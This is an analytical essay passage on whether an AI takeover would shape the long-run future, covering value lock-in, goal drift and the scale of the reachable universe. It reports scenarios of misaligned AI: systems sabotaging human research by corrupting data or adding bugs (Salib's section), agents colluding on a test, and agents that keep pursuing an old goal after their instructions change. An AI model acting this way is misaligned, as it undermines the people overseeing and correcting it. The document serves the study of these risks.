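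The fourth of the six steps in Karnofsky's claim requires that the result does last, not just that it could. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that lock-in is feasible, and a 50% chance that it would happen if it were feasible, would put 30% in the table for that step.

### From temporary power to permanent control

If the world has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it will never leave, it will almost certainly become locked in eventually. At 0.1% a year, the probability of lock-in is 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. This argument would fail if the yearly chance fell to zero, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a world where stable states had become permanently unlikely would already be stable in one respect.

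MacAskill argues in a Forethought essay that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have extremely long-lasting effects. He expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. People in power have usually tried to stay in power, and he sees no reason they would stop once AI gave them better tools for it.

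One way to keep an outcome in place would be to design the next generation's values. Children today don't simply inherit their parents' values, but developers choose what AI systems will want, and parents might one day choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects all sincerely loved the regime would not need to spy on them. Values could also be locked in without a dictator. If moral progress happens mainly because new generations question the views of older ones, it could stop in a free society where parents make sure that their children agree with them.

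People might also learn to edit their own minds. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Some changes would also remove any wish to reverse them. For example, someone could make themselves want to obey a teacher and want to keep that desire. Such changes would matter most if the people who made them also held power and never died.

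MacAskill thinks lock-in could happen without a single world ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely, even against stronger neighbours. A race to claim them would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, so the star systems could be divided up soon after an AI-driven explosion in growth.

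This argument is more speculative, because attackers have always found ways to overcome new defences. Even if defenders had a permanent advantage, it would fix only who owned the stars. The owners could still trade their star systems or change their minds about what to do with them, unless they had also fixed their own values or those of their successors.

Rulers would not need any of these tools to be perfect from the start. Imagine a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. During that time they find ways to hold on for another 20, and then for another 40. MacAskill calls this process lock-in escape velocity. If the leaders have a 10% risk of losing power in the first stage, and the risk halves at each later stage, their chance of surviving every stage is

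0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

They therefore have about an 81% chance of ruling for ever, and about half of the total danger comes in the first 10 years.

If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the leaders' chance of survival falls to 35% after ten stages and eventually approaches zero. But if each stage is twice as long as the one before, 27 stages cover more than a billion years, and the leaders have about a 6% chance of surviving them all. If every stage lasts only 10 years, they have almost no chance of surviving even 1,000 years.

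The chance of ruling for ever can be zero even if the risk of losing power falls at every stage. This happens, for example, if the risk is 10% in the first stage, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth, and keeps falling in that pattern. For the chance to be above zero, the risk has to fall quickly enough that the risks of all the stages add up to a finite total. MacAskill gives good reasons to expect the risk to fall, but nobody knows how fast.

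If he is right, the point of no return could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control. He thinks the American founders may already have passed it, which would be the case if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI-enforced institutions then preserve some of the founders' liberal values.

The same process could help people who don't want to fix their values yet. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how a short period of reflection could secure a longer one. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses a hypothetical society that first protects itself from disaster and then debates its values for hundreds of years, gradually becoming less likely to change its mind. Such a society could end up with highly stable values without choosing a moment to lock them in.

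## Whether victorious AI systems could keep their own values fixed

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* covers institutions whose founders know how to align AI. After an AI takeover, the rulers would themselves be AI systems that humans had tried and failed to align. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say only that this will probably happen if people don't solve alignment in time, so their argument doesn't address how long any one set of values would last among those rulers.

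AI systems that defeated humans might face the same problem their makers failed to solve. To become more capable, they would have to build, or turn themselves into, something smarter that still had their goals. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to royal succession. It argues that building a successor with your goals is not deeply different from keeping your own goals the same over time. So an AI that never built a successor would still face a version of the problem whenever it learned something new.

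### Aligning a successor

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this problem is about as hard for AI systems as it is for humans. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it comes to value bending metal into paper-clip shapes. It trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. The successor does better by the original reward because it makes more clips, but the first AI values bending, so it has created a powerful rival.

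The first AI can copy the reward because its developers wrote it down. Its love of bending is harder to copy, since it is spread across billions of numbers in the AI's network that nobody knows how to read.

Salib also considers two ways an AI could improve without new training. It could make millions of exact copies of itself, but if its goal were "maximise the metal that *I* bend", each copy would be a competitor. He thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. An AI could also run the same program on faster chips. Salib considers this fairly safe for the AI, although a much faster mind would face such different choices that its priorities might change.

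His worry about copies looks weaker after the Hugging Face attack, in which some of OpenAI's agents gave up their own chances on a test to help the group. Copies that make such sacrifices for each other are not natural rivals, at least on a short task.

AI systems may also find alignment easier than humans do. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that AI systems as capable as human researchers could do more alignment research in a few months than the field has done so far. They could also build each successor to be only slightly more capable than themselves. The essay presents this as a reason for hope about humanity's prospects, but it would help misaligned AI systems just as much. If those systems stayed united after a victory, they would also have plenty of time and no competitor forcing them to hurry.

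But their victory would be evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or fairly easy, and that humans fail 80% of the time if it is hard and 20% of the time, through haste, if it is fairly easy. If humans fail, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 80%. Humans would also have been using roughly the same small-steps method when they failed.

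### Whether they would stop improving

Salib concludes that an AI able to improve itself might choose not to. In his account, this depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving AI, recognising that an improved AI could threaten them, and aligning the improved AI. For example, if AI systems can align an improved AI before they can recognise the threat, they never have a reason to pause.

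Salib thinks AI systems will most likely become able to recognise the threat first, then to improve AI, and then to align it. To recognise the threat, a system only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve AI, it must also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment comes last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one with the right goals. If the abilities arrived in this order, AI systems would stop at roughly human ability until they had solved alignment. Salib finds most of the other orders reassuring too, because if alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, humans would probably solve it first.

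In an earlier paper, the economist Joshua Gans used formal models to reach a similar conclusion, but he assumed that AI systems could not solve alignment at all. Salib's argument does not depend on that assumption.

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, takes the usual view, contrary to Salib's, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib's argument also applies only to systems that care about what happens after they are replaced. A system that only wants to finish today's task has no reason to mind if its successor wants something else. So far, companies have decided when to build the next model, so continued progress in AI does little to test his theory.

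Salib thinks AI systems might agree to hold back together. There might be only a handful of them at first, which would make agreement easier. They might even sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs.

He presents all this as a reason to worry less about AI, but after a takeover it would make lock-in more likely. AI systems that knew they couldn't align a successor could keep the models they already had. A united group of winners would lose little by waiting to build new ones, though stopping development too early could keep them from settling other stars.

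If they did keep upgrading, how far their values drifted would depend on the number of upgrades, however many years they took. Suppose each new generation keeps 99% of what the previous one valued. After 20 generations, 82% of the original values remain. After 100, 37% remain, and after 1,000 almost none do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) derives a decline of this general shape in a formal model, where an agent that is imperfect at choosing the best action can lose its alignment exponentially as it modifies itself, but an agent that only lacks knowledge does not. A ruler that stopped after 20 upgrades would therefore keep far more of its original values than one that never stopped.

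### Experiments on goal drift

Several recent experiments have tested whether AI agents stick to a goal over a long task. In their *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to pursue a goal, such as maximising profit, then sent it emails and news stories that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, without ever ordering it to change. The drift score was the fall in the share of money invested according to the original goal. An agent that invested 80% that way when left alone and 60% under pressure scored 0.2.

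When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" reduced drift a lot. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent.

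Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), and almost all showed no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but often failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the trading tests.

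A regime trying to preserve its values has reason to worry about what a new AI system learns from its predecessor's records. Resetting a system's instructions may not be enough to prevent change. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports an experiment in which restoring an agent's original instructions did not restore its original behaviour, because the agent still had its memory.

In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. This is a failure in an assistant, but a regime might want its AI systems to behave this way. The researchers note that agents that resist drift could be more dangerous, since they could also pursue a bad goal for longer.

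Agents can also drift away from their instructions and towards values they learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with ten runs of each experiment. In one experiment, the instructions prioritised speed over security, while comments in the code contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed the instructions at first, but by the ninth task it was violating them in every run. When the instructions prioritised security and the comments contained arguments for speed, it drifted little. This is weak evidence that trained values are more durable than instructions, which would help AI rulers keep their values fixed, since nobody would be giving them instructions. But Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when the comments contained arguments for using personal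 data.

We can't infer much from this evidence about whether AI systems could keep their values fixed for a million years. In Menon and colleagues' basic test, each model completed ten runs of 30 steps, or 300 steps in all. A model that never drifted in those 300 steps could still have up to about a 1% chance of drifting at each step. At 1% per step, it would have a 0.004% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without drifting. Even agents designed to run continuously have short histories. *Springdrift* (2026) describes one that ran for 23 days, and a million years is about 16 million times longer.

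The agents in the trading and coding tests also had no way to protect their goals. They could not retrain themselves, set up supervisors or test a copy before trusting it. AI rulers could do all of these things, so their goals might be much more stable than those of the agents. But they would also have to cope with changes to their own design, which the tests left out.

### Humans staying out and AI values staying in

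AI systems that defeated humans might keep their values fixed, but humans could stay out of power even if those values changed. Human values have changed enormously since the invention of farming, and none of those changes put another species of ape in power. Chimpanzees have gained at most some nature reserves, which humans could take away.

If a takeover killed everyone, humans would stay extinct even if the winners' values later changed, unless some later AI chose to recreate them. If people survived, AI systems with changed values might hand power back to them or share it. The winners might also fight each other, and the losing side might look for human allies, although the war could kill the remaining humans. Humans would need something to offer, such as labour that the AI systems still depended on, and they would have to act before another group of AI systems took power. Their best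 chance would probably come in the first years after the takeover.

Suppose that in each century after a takeover, the survivors have a 1% chance of regaining control and a 4% chance of dying out. The chance that they regain control before they die out is then

1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20%

If there is a 75% chance that anyone survives the takeover, the overall chance of recovery is 15%. Only the 75% has a source, since it matches Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction. Better surveillance would make recovery less likely, and humans who did regain control could lose it again. Recovery is too unlikely to rely on, but likely enough that it would be a mistake to treat every defeat as permanent.

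Humans could remain powerless for billions of years under AI systems whose values kept changing. The defeat would still matter for all that time if AI-run worlds were worse on average than human-run ones. Suppose AI values change so much that things go well 10% of the time, while a human civilisation's values also change but things go well 30% of the time. Nobody could predict what either world would be like in the year one million, but the defeat would have made that year worse in expectation. However, if the values of both kinds of civilisation eventually varied over the same range, the difference between the two worlds would fade.

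Drift alone therefore doesn't refute Karnofsky's claim. Anything that pushed human and AI civilisations towards the same outcome would challenge it more seriously.

### Competition and selection

Competition might prevent victorious AI systems from keeping their values fixed. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky concludes that technology could greatly reduce most of the usual causes of change in societies. He is less sure about competition between societies, because even a government with total control at home could be attacked from outside.

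He suggests ways such attacks might end. The first group to automate research could turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress, and nobody could then challenge it. The major powers could also agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might turn out to be easy to defend.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that competition would end this way. He says MacAskill mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and stops anyone from deviating from them. In the other, many groups compete for a long time until the values that spread best become the most common.

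Hanson says that immortality is nowhere near enough to make one set of values last. A power would have to win everywhere and also keep its own values stable. Immortality doesn't produce a takeover, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals. It doesn't keep values stable either, since firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely but often change their values greatly, and even software "rots" over time. Hanson thinks only Bostrom's scenario of a single superintelligent AI comes close, and he has long been sceptical of it. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would eventually have to compete with aliens.

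His examples of changing values are not very convincing. Firms change partly because they replace their staff, and software rots largely because people keep changing it and the systems around it. A regime that used error correction and resets would be trying to prevent those changes. His point about winning everywhere is stronger, especially against Karnofsky's scenario, in which a large number of ordinary AI systems win. If those systems had different goals, their victory would leave many powers in charge. They would have to make a lasting treaty, or fight until one won, before any set of values could be locked in.

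If victorious AI systems kept competing with one another, natural selection might determine which values lasted. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that selection will shape AI systems much as it shaped animals. Selection requires only that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems can easily meet all three conditions. Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning that their behavior spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it to.

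Over long periods, even a tiny advantage is enough. Suppose one AI in a million belongs to a type whose numbers grow 1% a year faster than everyone else's. It will catch up with all the others combined after

ln(1,000,000) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 1,400 years

Even with an advantage of only one part in 100,000 a year, it will take about 1.4 million years, which is far less than a billion.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that AI development resembles dog breeding more than evolution in the wild, because people choose which systems to keep and can favor obedient, unaggressive ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter, the opposite of selfish. In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that selection is a proven way to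 produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that it works in computers as well as in living things. He considers this a stronger reason for concern than instrumental convergence.

The comparison with dogs may be a fair answer to Hendrycks while people do the breeding, but it is no reassurance about what happens after humans are defeated, when only AI systems could decide which kinds of AI to breed. Boudry and Friederich agree that Hendrycks could be right if AI systems "went feral" and reproduced without human control.

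AI rulers might still be able to prevent selection, which requires differences between individuals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that in biological evolution these differences come from copying errors, which digital systems can almost eliminate. AI systems would still diverge as they had different experiences, but resets and supervision could limit that too.

Selection might also leave goals unchanged. Suppose one AI wants to produce proofs and another only wants to spread. If both are patient, the first will also gather resources and defend itself, because it can then produce more proofs later. Neither has a competitive advantage, so selection favours neither goal. *AGI and Lock-in* lists this as one of four conditions under which values might become stable by default. The others are technological maturity, immortality, and easy, reliable ways to align AI with any goal. Misaligned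 AI systems would already be immortal, but they might lack the ability to align new ones. The argument about selection also fails for an AI that wants something now, because an AI that spends a tenth of its income on proofs each year will grow more slowly than a rival that reinvests everything.

### Three long-run futures

Karnofsky describes three kinds of future. In *full discretionary lock-in*, those in power can fix whatever features of society they like, and do. In a future of *predictable competitive dynamics*, they can control everything except attacks from outside, so the most productive and aggressive beings fill most of the galaxy and may do little but strive for resources. In *true dynamism*, power and values keep changing unpredictably. He thinks true dynamism might need deliberate measures to keep societies diverse and prevent the other two outcomes.

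He argues that if this century decides which of the three we get, it could be the most important century ever, even if the answer is true dynamism. That is a claim about the century, though, and a defeat by AI systems might not be what settles the question. The defeat has to make a lasting difference of its own:

| Future after an AI victory | Would the defeat matter for billions of years? |
| --- | --- |
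| Chosen lock-in | Yes, if humans would have ended up with different values |
| Predictable competition | Only if a world run by humans would have avoided the competition or softened its results |
| True dynamism | Only if later events went better or worse on average because humans had lost power |

In the first future, which AI systems win affects only which values are locked in. The second future most threatens Karnofsky's claim, because if competition would have turned human descendants into the same single-minded strivers, preventing an AI takeover would save the people alive at the time but leave the distant future much as it would have been anyway. Humans might do better if they could agree to limit competition before spreading into space. But AI systems might be better at reaching such agreements, since they may be able to make more believable promises to each other.

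The fourth of the six steps, that the result lasts as long as civilisation does, can therefore mean either that the winners keep one set of values or that humans stay out of power. These have different probabilities, and someone might give the first a 40% chance and the second an 80% chance. Karnofsky's claim depends only on the second, but anyone who uses the 80% has to compare a human future with the whole range of possible AI futures, including those in which the winners' original values disappear.

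## How long and how large the future at stake is

A defeat can shape the next billion years only if civilisation lasts that long. The fifth step in Karnofsky's claim is that civilisation will last for a very long time and grow very large. Lasting is the easier condition to meet, because a civilisation could survive for billions of years without ever leaving the solar system.

### Where the billions of years come from

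*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates that Earth will stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, and that the Sun has about 5.4 billion years left of a total lifetime of about 10 billion. Humans who stayed on Earth would therefore have only about a billion of those years. AI systems might last longer because they don't need food or breathable air, at least until the swelling Sun forced them to move.

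Other stars offer far more time. About 95% of them outlast the Sun, and the smallest can burn for up to 20 trillion years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, expects new stars to keep forming for at least another trillion years.

| Limit | Time from now |
| --- | --- |
| Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life | 1.1 billion years |
| The Sun reaches the end of its life | 5.4 billion years |
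| All galaxies outside our own small group move out of reach | 150 billion years |
| New stars stop forming | 1 trillion to 100 trillion years |

By these standards, "billions of years" is a modest figure for a civilisation that can leave the solar system.

### How much of the universe is within reach

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up, so most of the galaxies we can see are already too far away for anyone from Earth to reach. Ord uses the term "affectable universe" for everything that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach. Measured by where galaxies are now, its radius is 16.5 billion light years, compared with 46.4 billion for the observable universe. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable share is

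(16.5 ÷ 46.4)³ ≈ 0.045, or 4.5%

That still leaves about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

A spacecraft that maintains half the speed of light gets half as far as light does, so it could reach only an eighth as many galaxies. At a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach a thousandth as many, or 20 million. Below about 0.2% of the speed of light, a spacecraft starting from Earth can't escape the Milky Way.

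About three galaxies become unreachable every year, or one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting 100 million years about 2%. On these figures, a civilisation could take a very long time to decide what to do with the universe and lose almost nothing. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worth it if it improved the chance of success, or the quality of what people eventually built, by even one part in 5 billion.

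Distance also limits the reach of any one government. A ship or signal can make a round trip only to places within about 8.2 billion light years, a region of around 2 billion galaxies. Settlers beyond that could never report home, so nobody at home could check whether they had kept their founders' values. The protections against drift that *AGI and Lock-in* describes would have to work separately in each of those settlements.

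All these distances hold only if dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no limit to the number of reachable galaxies. If its density grew, it could eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and even atoms, and the future might be much shorter. When Ord wrote, measurements fitted a constant density but did not rule out the alternatives.

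### Whether a civilisation could spread that far

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out what it would take to settle every reachable galaxy. They use humans as their example to show how puzzling it is that we see no aliens. They make two main assumptions about future technology: people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and they will be able to automate any task. From the first, they infer that self-copying machines and AI are possible, and they expect both within the next few millennia.

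Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and turn the material into more solar collectors. These orbit the Sun and beam back energy for more mining. Because each round of collectors speeds up the next, the machines take Mercury apart completely in about 31 years. The collectors then turn a third of the Sun's output into usable power.

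That power drives launchers that fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket for slowing down and a 30-gram "replicator", which lands on an asteroid or planet, copies itself and builds whatever comes next. In the version with fusion rockets, the probes need 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules, and half the energy put into the launchers is lost. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so the launches take

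(1.37 × 10³⁰ ÷ 0.5) ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3) ≈ 21,600 seconds, or six hours

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-ton replicators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

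Their estimate of reachable galaxies is lower than Ord's figures suggest, partly because they count only bright galaxies and partly because the probes they model slow down as space expands.

The six-hour launch time depends on a 30-gram replicator, which nobody knows how to build. Armstrong and Sandberg defend it by noting that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram and can grow into trees that make more acorns. Their 500-ton alternative, based on a much more cautious design published in 1980, raises the launch time to as much as 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with a billion years.

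Collisions with dust look like a more serious problem. At 99% of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram can hit as hard as a grenade, so the plan allows 40 probes for each galaxy in the hope that one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with the distance and with the area of the probe's front, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume is one square centimetre. By their formula, the longest trips need about 31 probes per galaxy. With a front of ten square centimetres, they would need 31¹⁰, or roughly 800 trillion. Shielding, which the calculation leaves out, would reduce the number. Splitting the trip into ten shorter hops would also bring it back to about 31 per hop, but the trip would take longer. Spreading between galaxies therefore remains possible despite the dust, but the plan to fire probes straight at the most distant ones is fragile.

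In Forethought's essay, MacAskill restates Armstrong and Sandberg's result, and his energy estimate for the Milky Way also covers all the galaxies within reach. His spacecraft would carry an AGI and tiny robots, which would build an industry and then radio telescopes to receive further instructions. He differs from them mainly on timing. Armstrong and Sandberg were content to wait thousands of years for the technology, whereas MacAskill thinks widespread settlement could become possible surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up research.

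In both versions, machines make the journey. Ord thinks it would be particularly difficult for flesh-and-blood humans, because a craft would have to survive for millions of years between groups of galaxies. A human civilisation that spread this far would therefore have to rely on AI systems to act for it in places it could not supervise. AI systems that had defeated humans would face fewer obstacles because they would not need to carry people.

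### How many lives there could be

Bostrom has made several estimates of how many people could live in the future. For comparison, about 100 billion people have lived so far, according to Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*

| Who the estimate counts | Possible future lives | Multiple of all past lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological humans on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 100,000 |
| Biological humans across the reachable stars | 10³⁵ | 10²⁴ |
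| Digital minds across the reachable stars | 10⁵⁸ | 10⁴⁷ |

The first estimate does not depend on new technology. If Earth stayed habitable for another billion years and supported a billion people at a time, each living for 100 years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives. If the population stayed at today's level of about 8 billion, there would be eight times as many.

The second calculation starts from Bostrom's estimate that humans could reach between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars. If they settled 10¹⁹ planets, and each supported as many lives as Earth does in the first calculation, the total would be 10³⁵ lives. This requires a huge number of planets where people could live, but not digital minds.

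The third estimate assumes that computers could run minds like ours, that each of those minds would count as a life, and that the computers would be extremely efficient. If 10²⁰ stars each gave off as much energy as the Sun will over its whole lifetime, each of the 10⁵⁸ lives would get about a million joules. A human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, uses that much in less than a day, but a digital mind would have to run on it for a century.

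The third estimate applies only if digital minds could be conscious and would matter. Without it, the largest total falls by a factor of 10²³. The moral status of digital minds affects both sides of the comparison, since most minds in an AI-run future would be digital and many in a human-run future might be too.

Even 10⁵⁸ might not be the limit. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years, the background temperature will be about a trillionth of what it is now, so the same energy could in theory support a trillion times as much computing. He treats this as an upper bound because hardware might not work reliably in such cold, and others have questioned whether waiting for the universe to cool would help at all. But if it did, most of the lives in a digital future would come long after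 the first few billion years.

### How aliens could limit it

These estimates treat the reachable universe as empty. Hanson and colleagues think other civilisations are probably already spreading through it, because that would explain why humans appeared so early.

Most stars will outlast the Sun, so most of the time in which life could evolve is still to come. Suppose intelligent life has to pass through *n* "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* grows as *tⁿ*. If *n* is 6, doubling the available time makes success 64 times as likely, so long-lived planets should produce most of the intelligent life, and humans look strangely early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon occupy the whole universe, so any civilisation that arises in empty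 space must do so before they arrive.

Their model needs only three numbers. They estimate *n* from the history of life on Earth, with 6 as a middle value. They estimate how often expanding civilisations appear by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin. They infer that these civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we would see slower ones as enormous patches in our sky, while light from fast ones reaches us only shortly before they do.

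With these inputs, alien civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up controlling between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is less than 0.2% of the galaxies in Ord's affectable universe.

An AI victory could still matter for a billion years, because two expanding civilisations would first meet at their frontier, and much of their territory might be untouched for a long time afterwards. The model also does not predict what they would do next. They might keep a peaceful border for trillions of years, or one might destroy the other. The claim that the victors would rule for ever is much harder to defend, because they would have to hold out against neighbours who could be older and stronger.

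The timing is very uncertain. Humans would not look especially early if planets around small, long-lived stars rarely suited advanced life, though Hanson and colleagues argue that such planets would have to be almost entirely unsuitable to remove the puzzle. They also accept that their argument about how fast aliens expand fails if aliens change the look of their territory only subtly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expansion by machines could be hard to detect, in which case an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding towards us. Ord adds that a patient civilisation could hide by delaying any visible activity.

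### Who would use the space instead

The size of the future can exaggerate what a catastrophe would cost, because somebody else might use the same stars. MacAskill applies this first to human extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop technology and rebuild civilisation while Earth was still habitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. Taking both chances as 50%, the probability that someone fills the gap is

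1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, or 75%

If the replacements were as good as humans on average, preventing extinction would therefore add only a quarter as much long-run value as it would if the region were certain to stay empty. The cut depends on how good the replacements are. If their civilisations were worth half as much as ours, it would be 37.5%. If they were worth a third more, they would make up for the whole loss. (This counts only the long-run future, not the deaths of everyone alive.)

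Waiting even 100 million years for another species would put only about 2% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so the delay itself would matter little. The assumed 50% chance that another species would appear is harder to defend. If any of the hard steps came between early mammals and human technology, evolution would be unlikely to repeat it in the billion years Earth has left. Lowering the chance to 10% would reduce the cut from 75% to 55%.

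If Hanson and colleagues are right, however, expanding alien civilisations will eventually fill our region whatever happens on Earth, so the 50% for aliens should be close to 100%. Human extinction would then barely affect how much of the universe ends up in use.

In an AI takeover, the AI systems that would replace humans would already exist, so there would be no wait for another intelligent species to evolve or for aliens to arrive. If the civilisation they built were as good as a human one, the long-run loss would be close to zero, however many galaxies were involved. If it were worth half as much, the loss would be half the value of everything within reach. The size of the future multiplies any difference in value between the two civilisations, so it strengthens the case against a takeover only once someone shows that there is a difference.

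A takeover could also affect how much of the universe anyone used. The winning AI systems might have goals they could satisfy on Earth, or they might stop developing technology before they could leave it. They might also never allow distant settlements, to prevent rivals from emerging. Most of the reachable universe would then stay empty unless aliens arrived, and the loss would be much like that from extinction, even if the AI systems lasted for billions of years.

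## Whether a future run by AI would be worse

The sixth step in Karnofsky's claim compares the civilisation that humans would otherwise shape with the one that AI systems would build after defeating them. If *h* is the value of the human-run future and *a* the value of the AI-run one, the long-run cost of the defeat is

*h* − *a*

Both numbers are averages over the many ways each future might go. They leave out what happens to the people alive at the time.

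*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) rates how good a future would be on a scale that MacAskill developed with Fin Moorhouse. Extinction with no valuable successor counts as 0, and the best feasible future, defined as one that goes better than 99.99% of the possibilities, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.1 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

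| Human-run future (*h*) | AI-run future (*a*) | Long-run cost of defeat (*h* − *a*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.4 |

All these values are made up. The AI systems in the first row create nothing of value, while those in the second do fairly well. Yet the defeat loses twice as much value in the second row, because humans would have done so much better. In the third row, both civilisations waste most of their opportunities, but humans waste more, so the defeat is a long-run gain. The last row describes an AI-run future so full of suffering that having no civilisation would be better.

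Someone can be fairly sure that the AI-run future would be worse and still expect no loss on average. Suppose *h* is 0.1, and there is an 80% chance that *a* is 0 and a 20% chance that it is 0.6. The average value of *a* is then 0.12, slightly higher than *h*, even though the defeat would probably make the future worse. The 80% that a person might put in the table of six steps therefore means little without an estimate of how much better or worse things would be.

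### Why an AI-run future might be worth almost nothing

The best-known argument for a very low *a* comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile*. He claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that inherits human values in detail. Human values have many parts, and he thinks losing a single one could destroy almost all of the future's value.

For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another might care about feelings but not about what caused them, so it would feel that it had found love or helped a friend without doing either. A third might value everything humans do apart from conscious experience, and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last mind is possible.

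Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent mind need not find endless repetition pointless, because boredom is a peculiarity of how humans evolved. Most minds trying to maximise something would explore for as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. He gives a similar answer to people who say they would welcome a civilisation of strange beings with strange goals. Their taste for strangeness and variety is itself a human value, and an AI whose only goal was to make paper clips would have no reason to satisfy it.

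In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith looks for a more formal argument, and the closest he finds is a version of Goodhart's law. Two sets of values can agree about ordinary situations but disagree about extreme ones, and a mind that searches hard enough for what it wants will end up in extreme situations.

Suppose people value pleasure and discovery, and the value of a world is the resources spent on pleasure multiplied by the resources spent on discovery. With 100 units to spend, an even split is best and gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. Then an AI that wants only pleasure takes control. If it can shift only 10 units from discovery to pleasure, the world is worth 60 × 40 = 2,400, a loss of 4%. If it can shift all 50, the world is worth 100 × 0 = 0.

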